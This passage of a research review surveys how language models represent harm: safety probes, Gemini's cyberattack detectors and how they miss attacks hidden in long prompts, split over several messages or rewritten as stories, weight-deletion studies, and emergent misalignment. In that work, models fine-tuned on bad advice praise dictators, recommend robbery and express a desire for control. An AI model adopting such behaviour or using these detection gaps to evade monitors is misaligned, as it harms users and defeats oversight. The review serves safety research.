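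In *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026), David and Fomin of Zenity tested whether probes work better when the model has a reason to classify the input. After the user's message, they added a sentence telling the model to begin its reply by naming the input's class, and they read the activation at the end of that sentence. The software then discards the added sentence, so it doesn't affect the reply the user receives.

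David and Fomin tested probes on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B using 13 benchmarks, nine of which contain malicious prompts. They again left out one benchmark at a time. One version of the prompt called the classes "malicious" and "benign", and another called them "A" and "B" without explaining the letters. Other versions told the model to read the message carefully or stated an irrelevant fact about the ocean.

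The table shows the average change compared with adding nothing. The first number in each cell is the change in AUROC, multiplied by 100, and the second is the change in the detection rate at a 1% false alarm rate, in percentage points.

| Added sentence | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read carefully | −0.4, −9.1 | +0.8, +4.7 | +0.6, +17.3 |
| Classify as A or B | +3.6, −8.4 | +1.2, +4.2 | +2.7, +17.6 |
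| Classify as malicious or benign | +3.8, +19.6 | +0.6, +4.5 | +3.2, +24.2 |

The meaningless labels improved AUROC about as much as the real ones. David and Fomin conclude that asking the model to classify the input improves the ranking, whatever the classes are called, but they don't know why. Asking for any classification may make many properties of the input easier to read, or it may activate something specific to safety that the model learned in training. Testing the same sentence with probes for an unrelated property, such as task type, would help decide between these explanations.

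The meaningless labels look much worse at a realistic threshold, where false alarms must be rare. On HarmBench, the Llama probe caught 24.2% of harmful prompts with nothing added, 4.5% with the labels A and B, and 44.8% with the real labels. Naming the classes therefore matters a good deal at this threshold in Llama, but none of the added sentences made much difference in Qwen.

David and Fomin also examined the directions without training a probe. They took the difference between the mean activations of malicious and harmless prompts, leaving out one malicious source, and checked whether it separated that source from the harmless prompts. In Gemma, the AUROC was 0.74 without an added sentence and about 0.93 with one. The average cosine similarity between the directions for different sources rose from 0.18 without an added sentence to 0.90 when the sentence asked for a classification.

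The AUROC reached about 0.93 with any added text, including the fact about the ocean, so the improvement did not depend on the request to classify. This may be because, without an added sentence, the activation at the end of the prompt depends partly on how each message ends. A fixed sentence gives every prompt the same ending and lets the model process the message a little further.

In Llama and Qwen, the AUROCs were 0.93 and 0.96 with nothing added. This is some of the better evidence that varied malicious prompts share a direction, and that models represent the distinction between malicious and harmless prompts without being asked about it. It also suggests why Wang and colleagues' probes did so badly. Averaging over many sources should cancel cues peculiar to one source, such as sentence form, while using a single harmful collection keeps them. However, every comparison used the same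 pool of harmless prompts, so only the malicious half of each test was unfamiliar.

### Harm probes in Gemini

Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind faced similar problems when they built probes to catch requests for help with cyberattacks (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). The probes read activations from the middle of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Security experts wrote and labelled many of the short prompts, including legitimate questions that resemble attack requests, such as how hackers carried out a famous data breach.

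For practical reasons, Kramár and colleagues trained most of the probes only on short prompts. Gemini also accepts very long prompts. The long prompts in their tests averaged more than 900,000 tokens and were mostly computer code, with a harmful request placed somewhere in it. The table shows the share of attacks each detector missed and, in the last column, its false-alarm rate on long harmless prompts.

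| Detector | Short attacks | Attacks in long prompts | Attacks over several messages | Attacks rewritten as stories | False alarms, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe averaging over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% | 0.5% |
| Probe using the highest-scoring tokens | 8.4% | 0.0% | 2.7% | 3.9% | 44.0% |
| Probe using the highest-scoring window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% | 1.2% |
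| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked directly | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% | 0.7% |

Averaging token scores fails on long prompts because the many ordinary tokens outweigh a short harmful request. Suppose each token of a harmful request scores 10, each ordinary token scores −1, and the threshold is 0. A 100-token prompt with 50 harmful tokens averages 4.5, so the probe catches it. In a 900,000-token prompt, the same 50 harmful tokens raise the average only from −1 to about −0.9994, so the probe misses it.

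Taking the highest-scoring tokens instead avoids the dilution but creates the opposite problem. If each token had even a one-in-a-million chance of scoring too high by accident, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens would set off a false alarm about 59% of the time. (Neighbouring tokens are not really independent, so this is only a rough illustration.)

The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected compromises by averaging over windows of ten neighbouring tokens and taking the highest average. For a window ending at token t, the score is

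$$\bar{v}_t = \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j}$$

where v_j is the score of token j and α_j is a learned weight for how much that token matters. A short harmful passage can then stand out in a long prompt, but one odd token is less likely to trigger an alarm. A similar probe that took its weighted average over the whole prompt, without windows, missed 87.9% of the attacks in long prompts.

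This is the clearest case of a probe failing when the network's activations still contained the information it needed. Both probes used activations from the same network and had trained only on short prompts. The averaging probe missed nearly every attack in the long prompts, but the window probe caught 97% of them. If Kramár and colleagues had tried only the averaging probe, they might have concluded that Gemini's activations stop representing harmful requests in long documents.

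The selected probe also appears to detect more than the topic. It caught more than 91% of the short attacks but flagged only 6.7% of the short, legitimate security questions that resembled them. Its training data included questions of that kind, so this doesn't show that it would correctly classify an unfamiliar kind of legitimate request.

Attacks spread over several messages and attacks disguised as stories remain difficult to detect. The probe using the highest-scoring tokens missed few of them, but it also flagged 70% of harmless conversations about security, so its low miss rate is little evidence that it could tell attacks from harmless conversations. Gemini also missed a fifth of the disguised attacks when asked directly, so the difficulty may lie partly in the model's judgment and not just in the probes.

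Training a probe on long prompts also worked, but took 22 times as much computation. A method that needed less computation was to use the probe's result for clear cases and send the uncertain ones, about 8% of prompts, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. In Kramár and colleagues' tests, this combination made fewer errors than either the probe or the model alone, though the margins of error were wide. Google has since added probes based on this work to the public version of Gemini. According to Kramár and colleagues, the techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who keep adapting their prompts to avoid detection.

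## Whether different kinds of harm share one mechanism

Fomin's probes often missed harmful prompts from datasets left out of their training. One possible reason is that models have no single concept of harm. If a model represents malware, hate speech and physical injury separately, there is little reason to expect a probe trained on one to detect the others.

### Fifty-five probes that point the same way

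Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, trained linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B for 55 kinds of harm, including racial hate, employment scams and weapons. Each probe's weights form a direction in activation space, so they could ask how many dimensions the 55 directions span. Singular value decomposition splits a set of n vectors into perpendicular components with sizes σ₁, σ₂ and so on, from largest to smallest. The effective rank K is the smallest number of components that account for a chosen share of the total, here 95%:

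$$\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_K^2 \;\ge\; 0.95\,(\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_n^2)$$

K was 1 in every layer except the second-to-last, so the 55 directions lie almost along a single line.

To see what can produce such a result, suppose the directions are (10, 1, 0) for malware, (10, 0, 1) for hate speech and (10, −1, −1) for injury. The first coordinate contributes 300 of the total squared length of 304, so one component accounts for 98.7% and K = 1. That coordinate might measure harm, or it might measure whether a prompt is a question. If it measures question form, comparing against harmless prompts with the same phrasing would cancel it and leave (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, −1, −1). The largest component would then account for only 75%, so K = 2.

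The real probes could have this problem, because Shah and colleagues compared 10 harmful questions of each kind with 10 prompts from Alpaca, which are mostly commands. Using the same harmless prompts throughout also makes the directions more alike by chance. If the averages of all the groups are equally noisy, two otherwise unrelated directions will have a cosine of about 0.5, because half the noise in each comes from the shared prompts. With 55 such directions, one component would account for about 51% of the total. That is less than 95%, but a consistent difference in style between the harmful questions and the Alpaca prompts could account for the rest.

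In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) measured how much the comparison set affects directions representing unpleasant states. The cosine similarity between their pain and fear directions was 0.58 when they fitted both against neutral sentences, but 0.08 when they fitted both against a mixture that included other unpleasant states. Some of that drop is expected, because using the mixture also subtracts what pain and fear have in common.

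Other results from Shah and colleagues suggest their common direction is only partly about harm. Average accuracy fell from 90% on familiar data to 65% on harmful requests from HarmBench and harmless arithmetic problems. The weapons and data-theft probes both responded strongly to the words "the", "Halifax" and "Fairfield". After the researchers removed each probe's direction, new probes were still about 87% accurate, so one direction did not contain all the usable information.

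### Matching the harmless prompts

Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, controlled for style much better. They wrote 100 pairs of prompts for each of 11 kinds of harm, matching topic and sentence form. One pair asks for a plan for a hidden indoor operation, to grow either illegal cannabis or heirloom tomatoes. They fitted a direction v_c for each category and a general direction v_g on pairs from all the categories, then removed the general part:

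$$\tilde{v}_c = v_c - (v_c \cdot \hat{v}_g)\,\hat{v}_g$$

Here v̂_g is v_g scaled to length one. If the general direction captured everything harmful about a category, the remainder ṽ_c would contain only the category's subject matter, and adding ṽ_c to a harmless request should not make the model call the request harmful.

Park and colleagues tested this with Zhao and colleagues' reply-inversion question in a Gemma, a Llama and a Qwen model. The remainders for adult content and for hate, harassment and violence often changed the answer to "Certainly", but those for malware, fraud and economic harm had little or no effect. So the general direction seems to capture most of what makes malware harmful but miss part of what makes hate speech harmful. Park and colleagues scaled every remainder to the same length, so the test doesn't measure how large these parts are.

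The order of the categories was very similar in all three models, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.97. This is evidence of convergence, but the models all processed pairs from the same collection, so a few badly matched categories could have produced the same order in each. The order for refusals was less similar, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.80. In Qwen, the remainder for hate, harassment and violence raised the share of "Certainly" answers by 61 percentage points but made the model refuse only 1% of harmless requests.

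Different kinds of harm may start out partly separate and merge later in the network. When Park and colleagues added a category's remainder at one layer, activations in later layers usually moved toward the general harm direction, and moved further than after a random direction was added. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) reports that the harm signal appears at different depths for different categories. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it appeared on average around layer 9 for violence, 11 for hate speech and cyberattacks, and 19 for social stereotypes. The order was the same in an OLMo model. The paper concludes that one direction is not enough for stereotypes.

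This looks like a general harm signal with several more specific ones feeding into it, which would also explain why Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary by category. Models may still represent some unwanted requests quite separately from others. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) compares harmful requests with questions about the model itself, which the model also tends to refuse, and finds an angle of about 75 degrees between the directions for the two groups in Gemma-2-9B. A classifier trained directly on the two groups also separated them, so the harmless prompts shared by both directions do not explain the difference.

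### Deleting the weights that produce harmful answers

These experiments concern how models represent harmful requests. A model might still use unrelated parts of its network to write a virus and a racist tirade. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (April 2026), Orgad, Wei and colleagues tested this by deleting individual weights.

They disabled refusal in each model and collected its answers to 412 AdvBench requests. For each request and answer, the loss L is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the answer. They gave every weight W the score

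$$I(W) = W \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial W}$$

averaged over the examples. Setting W to zero changes the loss by roughly −I(W). For instance, a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −2 scores −1. Deleting it raises the loss by about 1, which makes the harmful answer about 2.7 times less likely. Weights with strongly negative scores therefore help to produce harmful answers.

Many of those weights also help with ordinary writing. To protect them, Orgad and colleagues computed the same score on 412 Alpaca tasks, ignored its sign, and kept every weight that ranked near the top. Three invented weights show the rule:

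| Weight | Score on harmful answers | Size of score on ordinary answers | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.0 | 0.01 | Delete |
| B | −1.2 | 0.90 | Keep, because ordinary answers depend on it |
| C | +0.8 | 0.02 | Keep, because it works against harmful answers |

They set the two cutoffs using separate validation examples. They then deleted about 5 to 10 of every million weights.

They then tried to get harmful answers from the edited models. Because a model could look safer just by refusing more often, in the hardest test they also disabled refusal and supplied the opening words of a compliant answer. An automatic grader scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how far it complied and how specific it was. On AdvBench requests not used to select the weights, the scores fell by 92 to 97% in one Llama and two Qwen models, while accuracy on trivia questions fell by no more than 10 percentage points.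 The edited models often produced incoherent or repetitive text instead of a usable answer.

The effect was weaker on requests from a different collection, HEx-PHI. Under the same kind of attack, Llama's score fell only from 0.67 to 0.35, and the edited 32-billion-parameter Qwen model still scored 0.46. The two tests used somewhat different settings, but the gap in results resembles the one for probes, which also do best on the collection they were trained on.

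To test whether different kinds of harm share weights, Orgad and colleagues selected weights using one category, deleted them, and measured the effect on another. They excluded prompts that belonged to both, such as a request for malware that steals personal data. Deleting the weights selected for malware substantially reduced hate speech, instructions for physical harm and adult content. Nearly every pair of categories gave a similar result. The weights selected for different kinds of harm also overlapped substantially, but they hardly overlapped with those selected for trivia questions.

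Several controls make the result more convincing:

- Deleting random weights, matched for size and position in the network, changed almost nothing.
- Deleting the next-ranked weights reduced harmful answers less than deleting the top-ranked ones.
- Applying the same method to factual knowledge failed to isolate it. Trivia accuracy and the ability to produce harmful answers fell together.

Factual knowledge is a rather easy comparison, however, because nearly every answer draws on it. A narrower skill, such as writing limericks, would better test whether harmful answers are unusually easy to isolate.

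The shared weights may also have more to do with what models learn to refuse than with harm. After the deletion, Llama refused 70% of harmless questions about financial advice, up from 2%. The Qwen models usually apologised and then answered. Orgad and colleagues say this happened because such questions are close to requests that models learn to refuse. They originally titled the paper *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism* and described the weights as general across harm types. In the current version, they claim only that different harms share components, which fits the evidence better.

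### Recognising harm without producing it

The edited models could still identify harmful requests and explain the danger. The table gives scores before and after the deletion:

| Ability | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Producing harmful answers (0 to 1) | 0.55 → 0.04 | 0.17 → 0.00 |
| Calling harmful requests harmful | 99% → 100% | 99% → 90% |
| Calling harmless requests harmful | 2% → 32% | 0% → 8% |
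| Explaining the harm (1 to 5) | 4.6 → 4.2 | 5.0 → 3.9 |

Orgad and colleagues had to supply the start of each answer for these tests, because the edited models otherwise refused almost every request to explain a danger. Recognition got worse, with Llama's false alarm rate rising to nearly a third, but the models lost far more of their ability to produce harmful answers. Further training on 30 harmful examples restored much of that ability, so the deletion had not erased the underlying knowledge.

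A separate causal study, *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?* (2026), likewise concludes that early layers detect whether a prompt is harmful and later layers generate the answer. The shared weights are therefore evidence about how models produce harmful text, and only indirectly about their concept of harm.

Orgad and colleagues also tried to delete the ability to recognise harm. In Llama, they couldn't do so without also destroying trivia accuracy and coherent writing. This is roughly what one would expect if recognising harm is part of a model's general understanding of the world, as the natural abstraction hypothesis suggests, but it could also mean that the method is poor at isolating this ability. When asked whether requests were harmful, the edited Qwen model answered "no" for every harmful and harmless request, yet it still refused 81% of the harmful ones. The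 edit may therefore have made it answer "no" without removing the concept.

Refusal, unlike harmful answering, was localised. Deleting the refusal weights in five to seven consecutive layers worked as well as deleting them in every layer. Deleting the harmful-answering weights in a consecutive quarter of the layers never worked as well as deleting them all.

### What alignment training changes

Harmful answering is much harder to isolate in base models. Orgad and colleagues deleted more and more weights and recorded how far harmfulness could fall before trivia accuracy dropped by more than 5 percentage points. Harmfulness fell by 92% in the tuned Llama but by 48% in its base model.

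In OLMo-3, the change appears in stages. The table gives the largest reductions in harmfulness achieved while trivia accuracy fell by at most 10 points. In both tests, the researchers supplied the start of a compliant answer.

| Training stage | Refusal left in place | Refusal disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 47% | not tested |
| Further pretraining | 55% | not tested |
| Training on long texts | 78% | not tested |
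| Fine-tuning on example answers | 82% | 39% |
| Training on preferred answers | 98% | 94% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99% | 96% |

After fine-tuning on example answers, most of the reduction came from increased refusal and disappeared when the researchers disabled refusal. After training on pairs of better and worse answers, most of the reduction remained with refusal disabled. A Mistral model trained to follow instructions but without explicit safety training reached only 40% with refusal disabled, so instruction training alone does not seem to produce the separation. It is less clear that safety examples produce it, because training on answer pairs differs from fine-tuning in method as well as content, and nobody has repeated it without those examples.

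This is evidence against base models having a separate mechanism for producing harm, but only weak evidence against harm being a natural category. A learner can have a category without having a separate skill for producing the things in it. A programmer knows the difference between a backup tool and ransomware but uses the same skills to write both. Similarly, without safety training, there is no reason for a base model's ability to write ransomware to be separate from its other programming ability. Probes test a base model's concept of harm directly, and Llorente-Saguer and Tsatsos used them to find a usable harm signal before safety training.

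The OLMo results weaken one argument for naturalness, though. If safety training groups malware with hate speech, the grouping may only reflect what companies teach models to refuse. Still, training might group them most easily by using a concept of harm the model already has.

To separate these explanations, researchers could train copies of a base model to refuse an arbitrary set of topics, such as tulips, medieval kings and chess openings. If the weights for answering those questions became as separable and as shared as the weights for harmful topics, refusal training would be enough to explain the result. If harmful topics came to share weights faster or with fewer examples, that would suggest the base model had already grouped them.

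### Bad advice that nobody asked for

Orgad and colleagues also applied the method to emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples starts to misbehave more broadly. Their examples were bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous recommendations about extreme sports. They trained a model on 5,000 examples of one kind and scored the weights on its answers to another 1,000 questions. Then they deleted the selected weights from the original model and trained it on the same 5,000 examples.

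The edited models still learned to give the bad advice but misbehaved less on other subjects. Asked what to do about an annoying husband, a model trained on bad medical advice had suggested stealing from him. The edited version suggested couples therapy. Weights selected with one kind of advice often protected against another kind as well, so these failures seem to share weights. (*Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* looks for something similar in activations.)

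Deleting the weights for harmful answers did not reliably reduce emergent misalignment, so complying with a harmful request and volunteering harmful advice depend on largely different weights. This is the clearest evidence against a single mechanism for all harmful output.

### Harm to the listener and harm to the speaker

The experiments so far sort harm by type, but harm also has a victim. Tagliabue and colleagues fitted a direction in 25 models, both base and tuned, that separates sentences about pain from sentences about fear, anger, bodily sensations and neutral subjects. They then measured it in 420 conversations, just before the model's reply. The scores below are in standard deviations from each model's average:

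| Conversation | Pain direction | Fear direction |
|---|---|---|
| User insults, threatens or pressures the model | +0.43 | +0.16 |
| User describes their own suffering | −0.60 | +0.38 |
| Neutral | −0.35 | −0.74 |

In all 25 models, the pain direction scored higher for hostility toward the model than for the user's suffering. A user's broken arm or kidney stone scored lowest, below casual chat. "Pain" describes the sentences used to fit the direction, and these measurements don't show whether a model experiences anything.

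The two kinds of conversation also differ in content, such as insults versus grief. To control for this, Tagliabue and colleagues had the user aim the same words at themselves, so "You're an idiot" became "I'm an idiot". The average score fell from +0.58 to +0.12. Kind messages that addressed the model as "you" averaged −0.03, so the word "you" doesn't explain the high scores either. Directions built from word meanings alone did not reproduce the gap between the two kinds of conversation.

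The direction may track whoever speaks next rather than the model itself. When the researchers swapped the roles, so that the assistant insulted the user and the user was about to reply, the pattern hardly changed. It also held when they gave the model another identity, such as Marie Curie or a talking teapot. When they presented the same lines as dialogue in a novel, the gap shrank to about a fifth of its usual size.

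A model can therefore represent similar hostile words differently depending on whom they target. Fitting harm directions on requests doesn't test this, because the victim in a request is usually a third party or nobody in particular. Two networks could classify the same requests as harmful and still differ in how they represent an attack on a listener, a speaker or a bystander.

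## Narrow harmful training that makes models broadly misaligned

Emergent misalignment is evidence about how a model groups bad behaviour when nobody has labelled it, whereas fitting a probe requires a researcher to decide in advance which prompts are harmful. Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025, when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, praising dictators and recommending crimes.

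Betley and colleagues had another language model grade each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excludes gibberish. Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. It was 20% on eight questions Betley and colleagues had selected but 6% on a set of 48 they had fixed in advance.

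When Betley and colleagues presented the same vulnerable code as material for a security course, most of the broad misalignment disappeared, so the code can't be the whole cause. The effect seems to depend on what the answer implies about whoever wrote it, since a teacher and a saboteur can write the same flawed function. This difference may appear only in large models, though. Nadaf found that a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time after training on the insecure code and 4.5 to 8.0% of the time after training on the educational version.

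The spread from one harmful behavior to others suggests that something in the model already connects them, and a concept of harm is one candidate. If the model stored insecure code, bad medical advice and admiration for tyrants separately, there would be no obvious reason for training on one to change the others.

### One direction in several misaligned models

In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues looked for this connection in the activations. They took a direction from one misaligned model and found that removing it also reduced misbehaviour in models trained on different data. Yet another trained adapter had almost no geometric overlap with the direction, with a cosine of 0.04. (An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a researcher trains while leaving the original weights alone.)

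These two findings are compatible, because an adapter can write one direction into the activations and later layers can turn it into another. Suppose a later layer maps both (1, 0) and (0, 1) to (0, 1). An adapter that writes (1, 0) then has the same effect as one that writes (0, 1), even though the two directions are at right angles. This is another case of Venkatesh and Kurapath's point about steering vectors. But two unrelated mechanisms would also have a cosine near zero, so the evidence for a shared mechanism has to come from the removal experiment.

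Nadaf measured the overlap in activations using three published versions of one Qwen model, trained on the same three kinds of bad advice that Orgad and colleagues used, about medicine, finance and extreme sports. Training shifted the activations in very similar ways. The shifts scored 0.90 on a similarity index, compared with 0.11 for matched random adapters.

Nadaf also tested whether the training carried over between subjects, by measuring how strongly a model prefers a misaligned answer a⁺ to an aligned answer a⁻ of similar length:

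$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\log p(a_i^{+} \mid q_i) - \log p(a_i^{-} \mid q_i)\right]$$

Training on bad financial advice raised M by 51 on medical questions, while training on bad medical advice raised it by only 11 on financial ones. Both increases are in the expected direction, but the difference between them suggests that the two lessons aren't interchangeable. (*Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behaviour* reports similar overlap in the weights.)

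All three versions come from the same Qwen model, so a common direction shows how one network groups bad behaviour, but doesn't show that separately trained networks converge. The better evidence for convergence is that narrow training changes behaviour in similar ways in GPT-4o, Qwen and Gemma models, though models that behave alike could still have different internal concepts.

### Why the general lesson is easier to learn

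A model trained only on bad medical advice could learn to give bad advice only about medicine, or to behave badly in general. Both solutions fit the training data. In a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), Soligo, Turner and colleagues found that the general solution is more stable and more efficient than the narrow one.

A solution is more efficient if it fits the data better for a given amount of change to the weights. Researchers can compare two solutions by scaling both changes to the same size and checking which gives the lower loss on the training answers. A solution is more stable if its loss rises less when the weights are slightly off, which researchers can test by adding equal amounts of noise to both. Both comparisons measure loss only on the narrow task, so misbehaving on other subjects doesn't improve the general solution's results.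 According to *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, an earlier post on the same question found that a generally misaligned solution consistently reached lower loss even on that task.

An invented model with two adjustable weights shows why generality can be efficient. Its tendency to give bad advice is

$$b = w_{\text{general}} + w_{\text{medical}} \cdot m$$

where m is 1 for medical questions and 0 for all others. Both weights start at 0, and the training data, which are all medical, require b = 2. The narrow solution sets the weights to (0, 2), a change of length 2. The solution (1, 1) fits the data equally well with a change of length 1.41, and it also raises b to 1 on every other subject. Ordinary training finds (1, 1), because on medical questions both weights affect the answer equally and so receive equal updates.

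In this example, the bad advice spreads to other subjects only because a general weight already exists. If each subject had only its own weight, training on medicine would change only the model's answers about medicine.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* tests whether a different training schedule can avoid the general solution. In one model and one domain, none of 29 schedules improved broad alignment while keeping training loss similar or lower. This fits the idea that the general solution is easier to find. However, the schedules varied only the size of the training steps over time. Penalising changes in behaviour on other subjects would be a more direct way to force a narrow solution.

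The preference for a general solution resembles what the natural abstraction hypothesis predicts. Wentworth and Lorell's intuition was that a learner with limited bandwidth favours the smallest sufficient summary, and one general change is a smaller summary than a list of exceptions. But the experiments measure how easily a model reuses a category it already has, not why it has that category. Human writing groups frauds, quacks and tyrants together, and reusing that grouping would also be efficient for a model that learned it from this writing. The convergent abstraction hypothesis therefore predicts the same result.

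### Persona features in OpenAI's models

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), an OpenAI team different from the two Wang teams above, looked for the shared element in GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, and had GPT-4o write correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. Training on any set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, while training on the correct answers did not. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

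They then repeated the experiment on a "helpful-only" GPT-4o. OpenAI had removed refusals from this model's training data and rewarded it for answering every request. Before training on the bad advice, it scored 7% on their measure of misalignment because of a few narrow problems, such as suggesting suicide to vulnerable users. Afterwards, it was about as broadly misaligned as the ordinary GPT-4o was after the same training.

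In the deletion experiments of Orgad and colleagues, different harms might have shared weights only because companies train models to refuse them. But refusal training can't explain why training on bad car advice leads a helpful-only model to suggest bank robbery, since that model had no refusal training. It did have other training that a base model lacks, which could have helped create the connection.

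Wang and colleagues also trained versions of the reasoning model o3-mini by reinforcement learning, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. Broad misalignment still appeared, even though a reward is a single number and contains far less information than a written example. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the training draws on a representation already in the model, which seems reasonable.

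To find that representation, they trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's middle layer, using text from its pretraining. They compared each feature's average activation before and after the harmful training and selected 1,000 with large increases. Then they steered the original model with each one and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

The strongest of the ten features was the "toxic persona" feature. In ordinary text, it responds most to the speech of morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model answer in the style of a comic villain, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misbehaviour. Several of the other nine features respond to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice and lists of what not to do.

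The rise in the toxic persona feature separated every misaligned model from every aligned one. This is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be, because Wang and colleagues had chosen the features partly for rising in misaligned models. Stronger evidence is that the feature rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, while misaligned answers didn't appear until the bad share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

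### A concept of harm or a villain

A feature that responds to villains' speech represents something about the speaker rather than harm itself. A news report of a massacre, for example, describes harm in the voice of an ordinary journalist. The security-course result also fits a learned character better than a learned concept of harm, since the code is equally dangerous in both versions and only the apparent author changes. Some of the reasoning models' written thoughts fit a character better too, because they mention adopting a "bad boy" persona after the models learned to write insecure code.

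Nadaf tried to isolate how a speaker's described character affects a model's activations. Nadaf gave a Qwen model the same answer twice, once after an instruction that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as careful. Any difference in activations over the answer's words therefore had to come from the description. Nadaf reduced these differences to four directions in each of four subjects (medicine, finance, sports and code). The average overlap between subjects was 0.513, compared with 0.0008 expected for random directions.

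Nadaf then used these directions, all extracted before any harmful training, in two experiments:

- Removing them from the activations throughout training on bad advice lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Removing random directions left it at 27.5%.
- Adding them to the original model produced misaligned answers at a rate that rose with the strength of the push, up to 45.4%. A random vector of equal size produced none.

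The removal result has a serious weakness because the model also failed to learn the bad advice. Its score on the narrow task fell from 0.902 to zero, so it had no narrow lesson to generalize from. Removing the same directions after training eliminated only about a third of the misalignment. The addition result is stronger evidence that something like a character was available beforehand. However, "dangerously reckless" describes a character in terms of harm, so the method doesn't fully separate character from harm.

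Harmless falsehoods provide a cleaner test, because they should not activate a concept of harm. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on wrong answers about arithmetic, trivia, cooking and sports rules, sorted into five levels of wrongness. When the training answers were about arithmetic, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the most extreme. Across the four subjects, the less the model had believed the answers before training, the more misaligned it became.

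Very wrong answers are also strange and may require larger changes to the model, so disbelief may not be the cause. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues ran a second experiment with 12 recent events, training a separate model on a false version of each. One kind of training data came from instructions to assert the false outcome and never admit it was false. The other kind described a world in which the false outcome had happened. Models trained on the second kind believed the falsehood more deeply, and for 11 of the 12 events they were less misaligned than models trained on the first.

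With the first kind of data, the model became more misaligned the more strongly it still represented the true outcome, as measured by a truthfulness probe. The correlation was 0.96, although one fact, about Pluto, misaligned the model more than this pattern predicts. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, flagged at most 2.2% of any false-fact dataset as harmful.

These results count against the idea that the shared element is purely a concept of harm, since a model can become malicious from practice at stating things it represents as false. Such training may teach the model to act like a liar, which is a recognisable kind of character. After training on wrong answers, the models' activations moved most along directions for dishonesty, overconfidence and Machiavellianism. But this explanation is also incomplete, because the two kinds of false data looked about equally dishonest along such directions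 before training, yet misaligned the models to different degrees.

Narrow harmful training may also produce several related personas rather than a single shift from good to evil. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more crimes but not make more factual errors, while a feature for satire did produce factual errors. Models trained on insecure code more often expressed a desire for control, and models trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful advice.

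Of the four meanings of "harm", hostility in an agent is the closest to a stock villain, but the villain also has other traits, such as a tone of voice and a contempt for truth. A model could recognise the villain using a very good concept of a harmful aim, or it could imitate the villain's speech without representing aims at all. One way to distinguish these possibilities would be to train one model on answers that are cruel but true, and another on harmful answers from a sincere but badly informed adviser. If both became as broadly misaligned as a model trained on deliberately bad advice, harm would look like the common factor.

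### Close neighbours in a crowded space

A paper for the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) offers a rival explanation that doesn't depend on a concept of harm or a character. Networks represent more features than their activations have dimensions, so the features can't all be perpendicular, and strengthening one also strengthens its neighbours. On this view, training on bad medical advice leads to other misbehaviour because the harmful features happen to lie close together.

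The geometry is simple. If training pushes the activations by an amount η along feature i, the reading along feature j changes by

$$\Delta s_j = \eta \, (f_i \cdot f_j)$$

where f_i and f_j are the two features' directions, scaled to length one. Suppose bad medical advice has a cosine of 0.3 with recommending crimes and 0 with baking. A push of 10 along the first feature then raises the reading for crime by 3 and leaves baking alone. Nothing in this calculation requires a separate feature that means "harmful".

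Some of Nadaf's measurements fit this explanation. Nadaf compared the first training update with the change in weights that would most increase the preference for misaligned answers. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.0192 for insecure code and 0.0233 for harmless chat, compared with almost exactly zero for a random direction. So at the start of training, nearly any text pushes the model slightly toward the misaligned answers, presumably because so many features overlap. When the code was identical, presenting it as insecure instead of educational increased the push by only about 7%.

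The content of the data matters much more by the end of training. Training on a mixture of bad data from four subjects produced misaligned answers 26.9% of the time, compared with 1.0% for a harmless mixture of the same size and variety. General crowding of features can't explain that difference unless the bad features lie closer to one another than to harmless ones.

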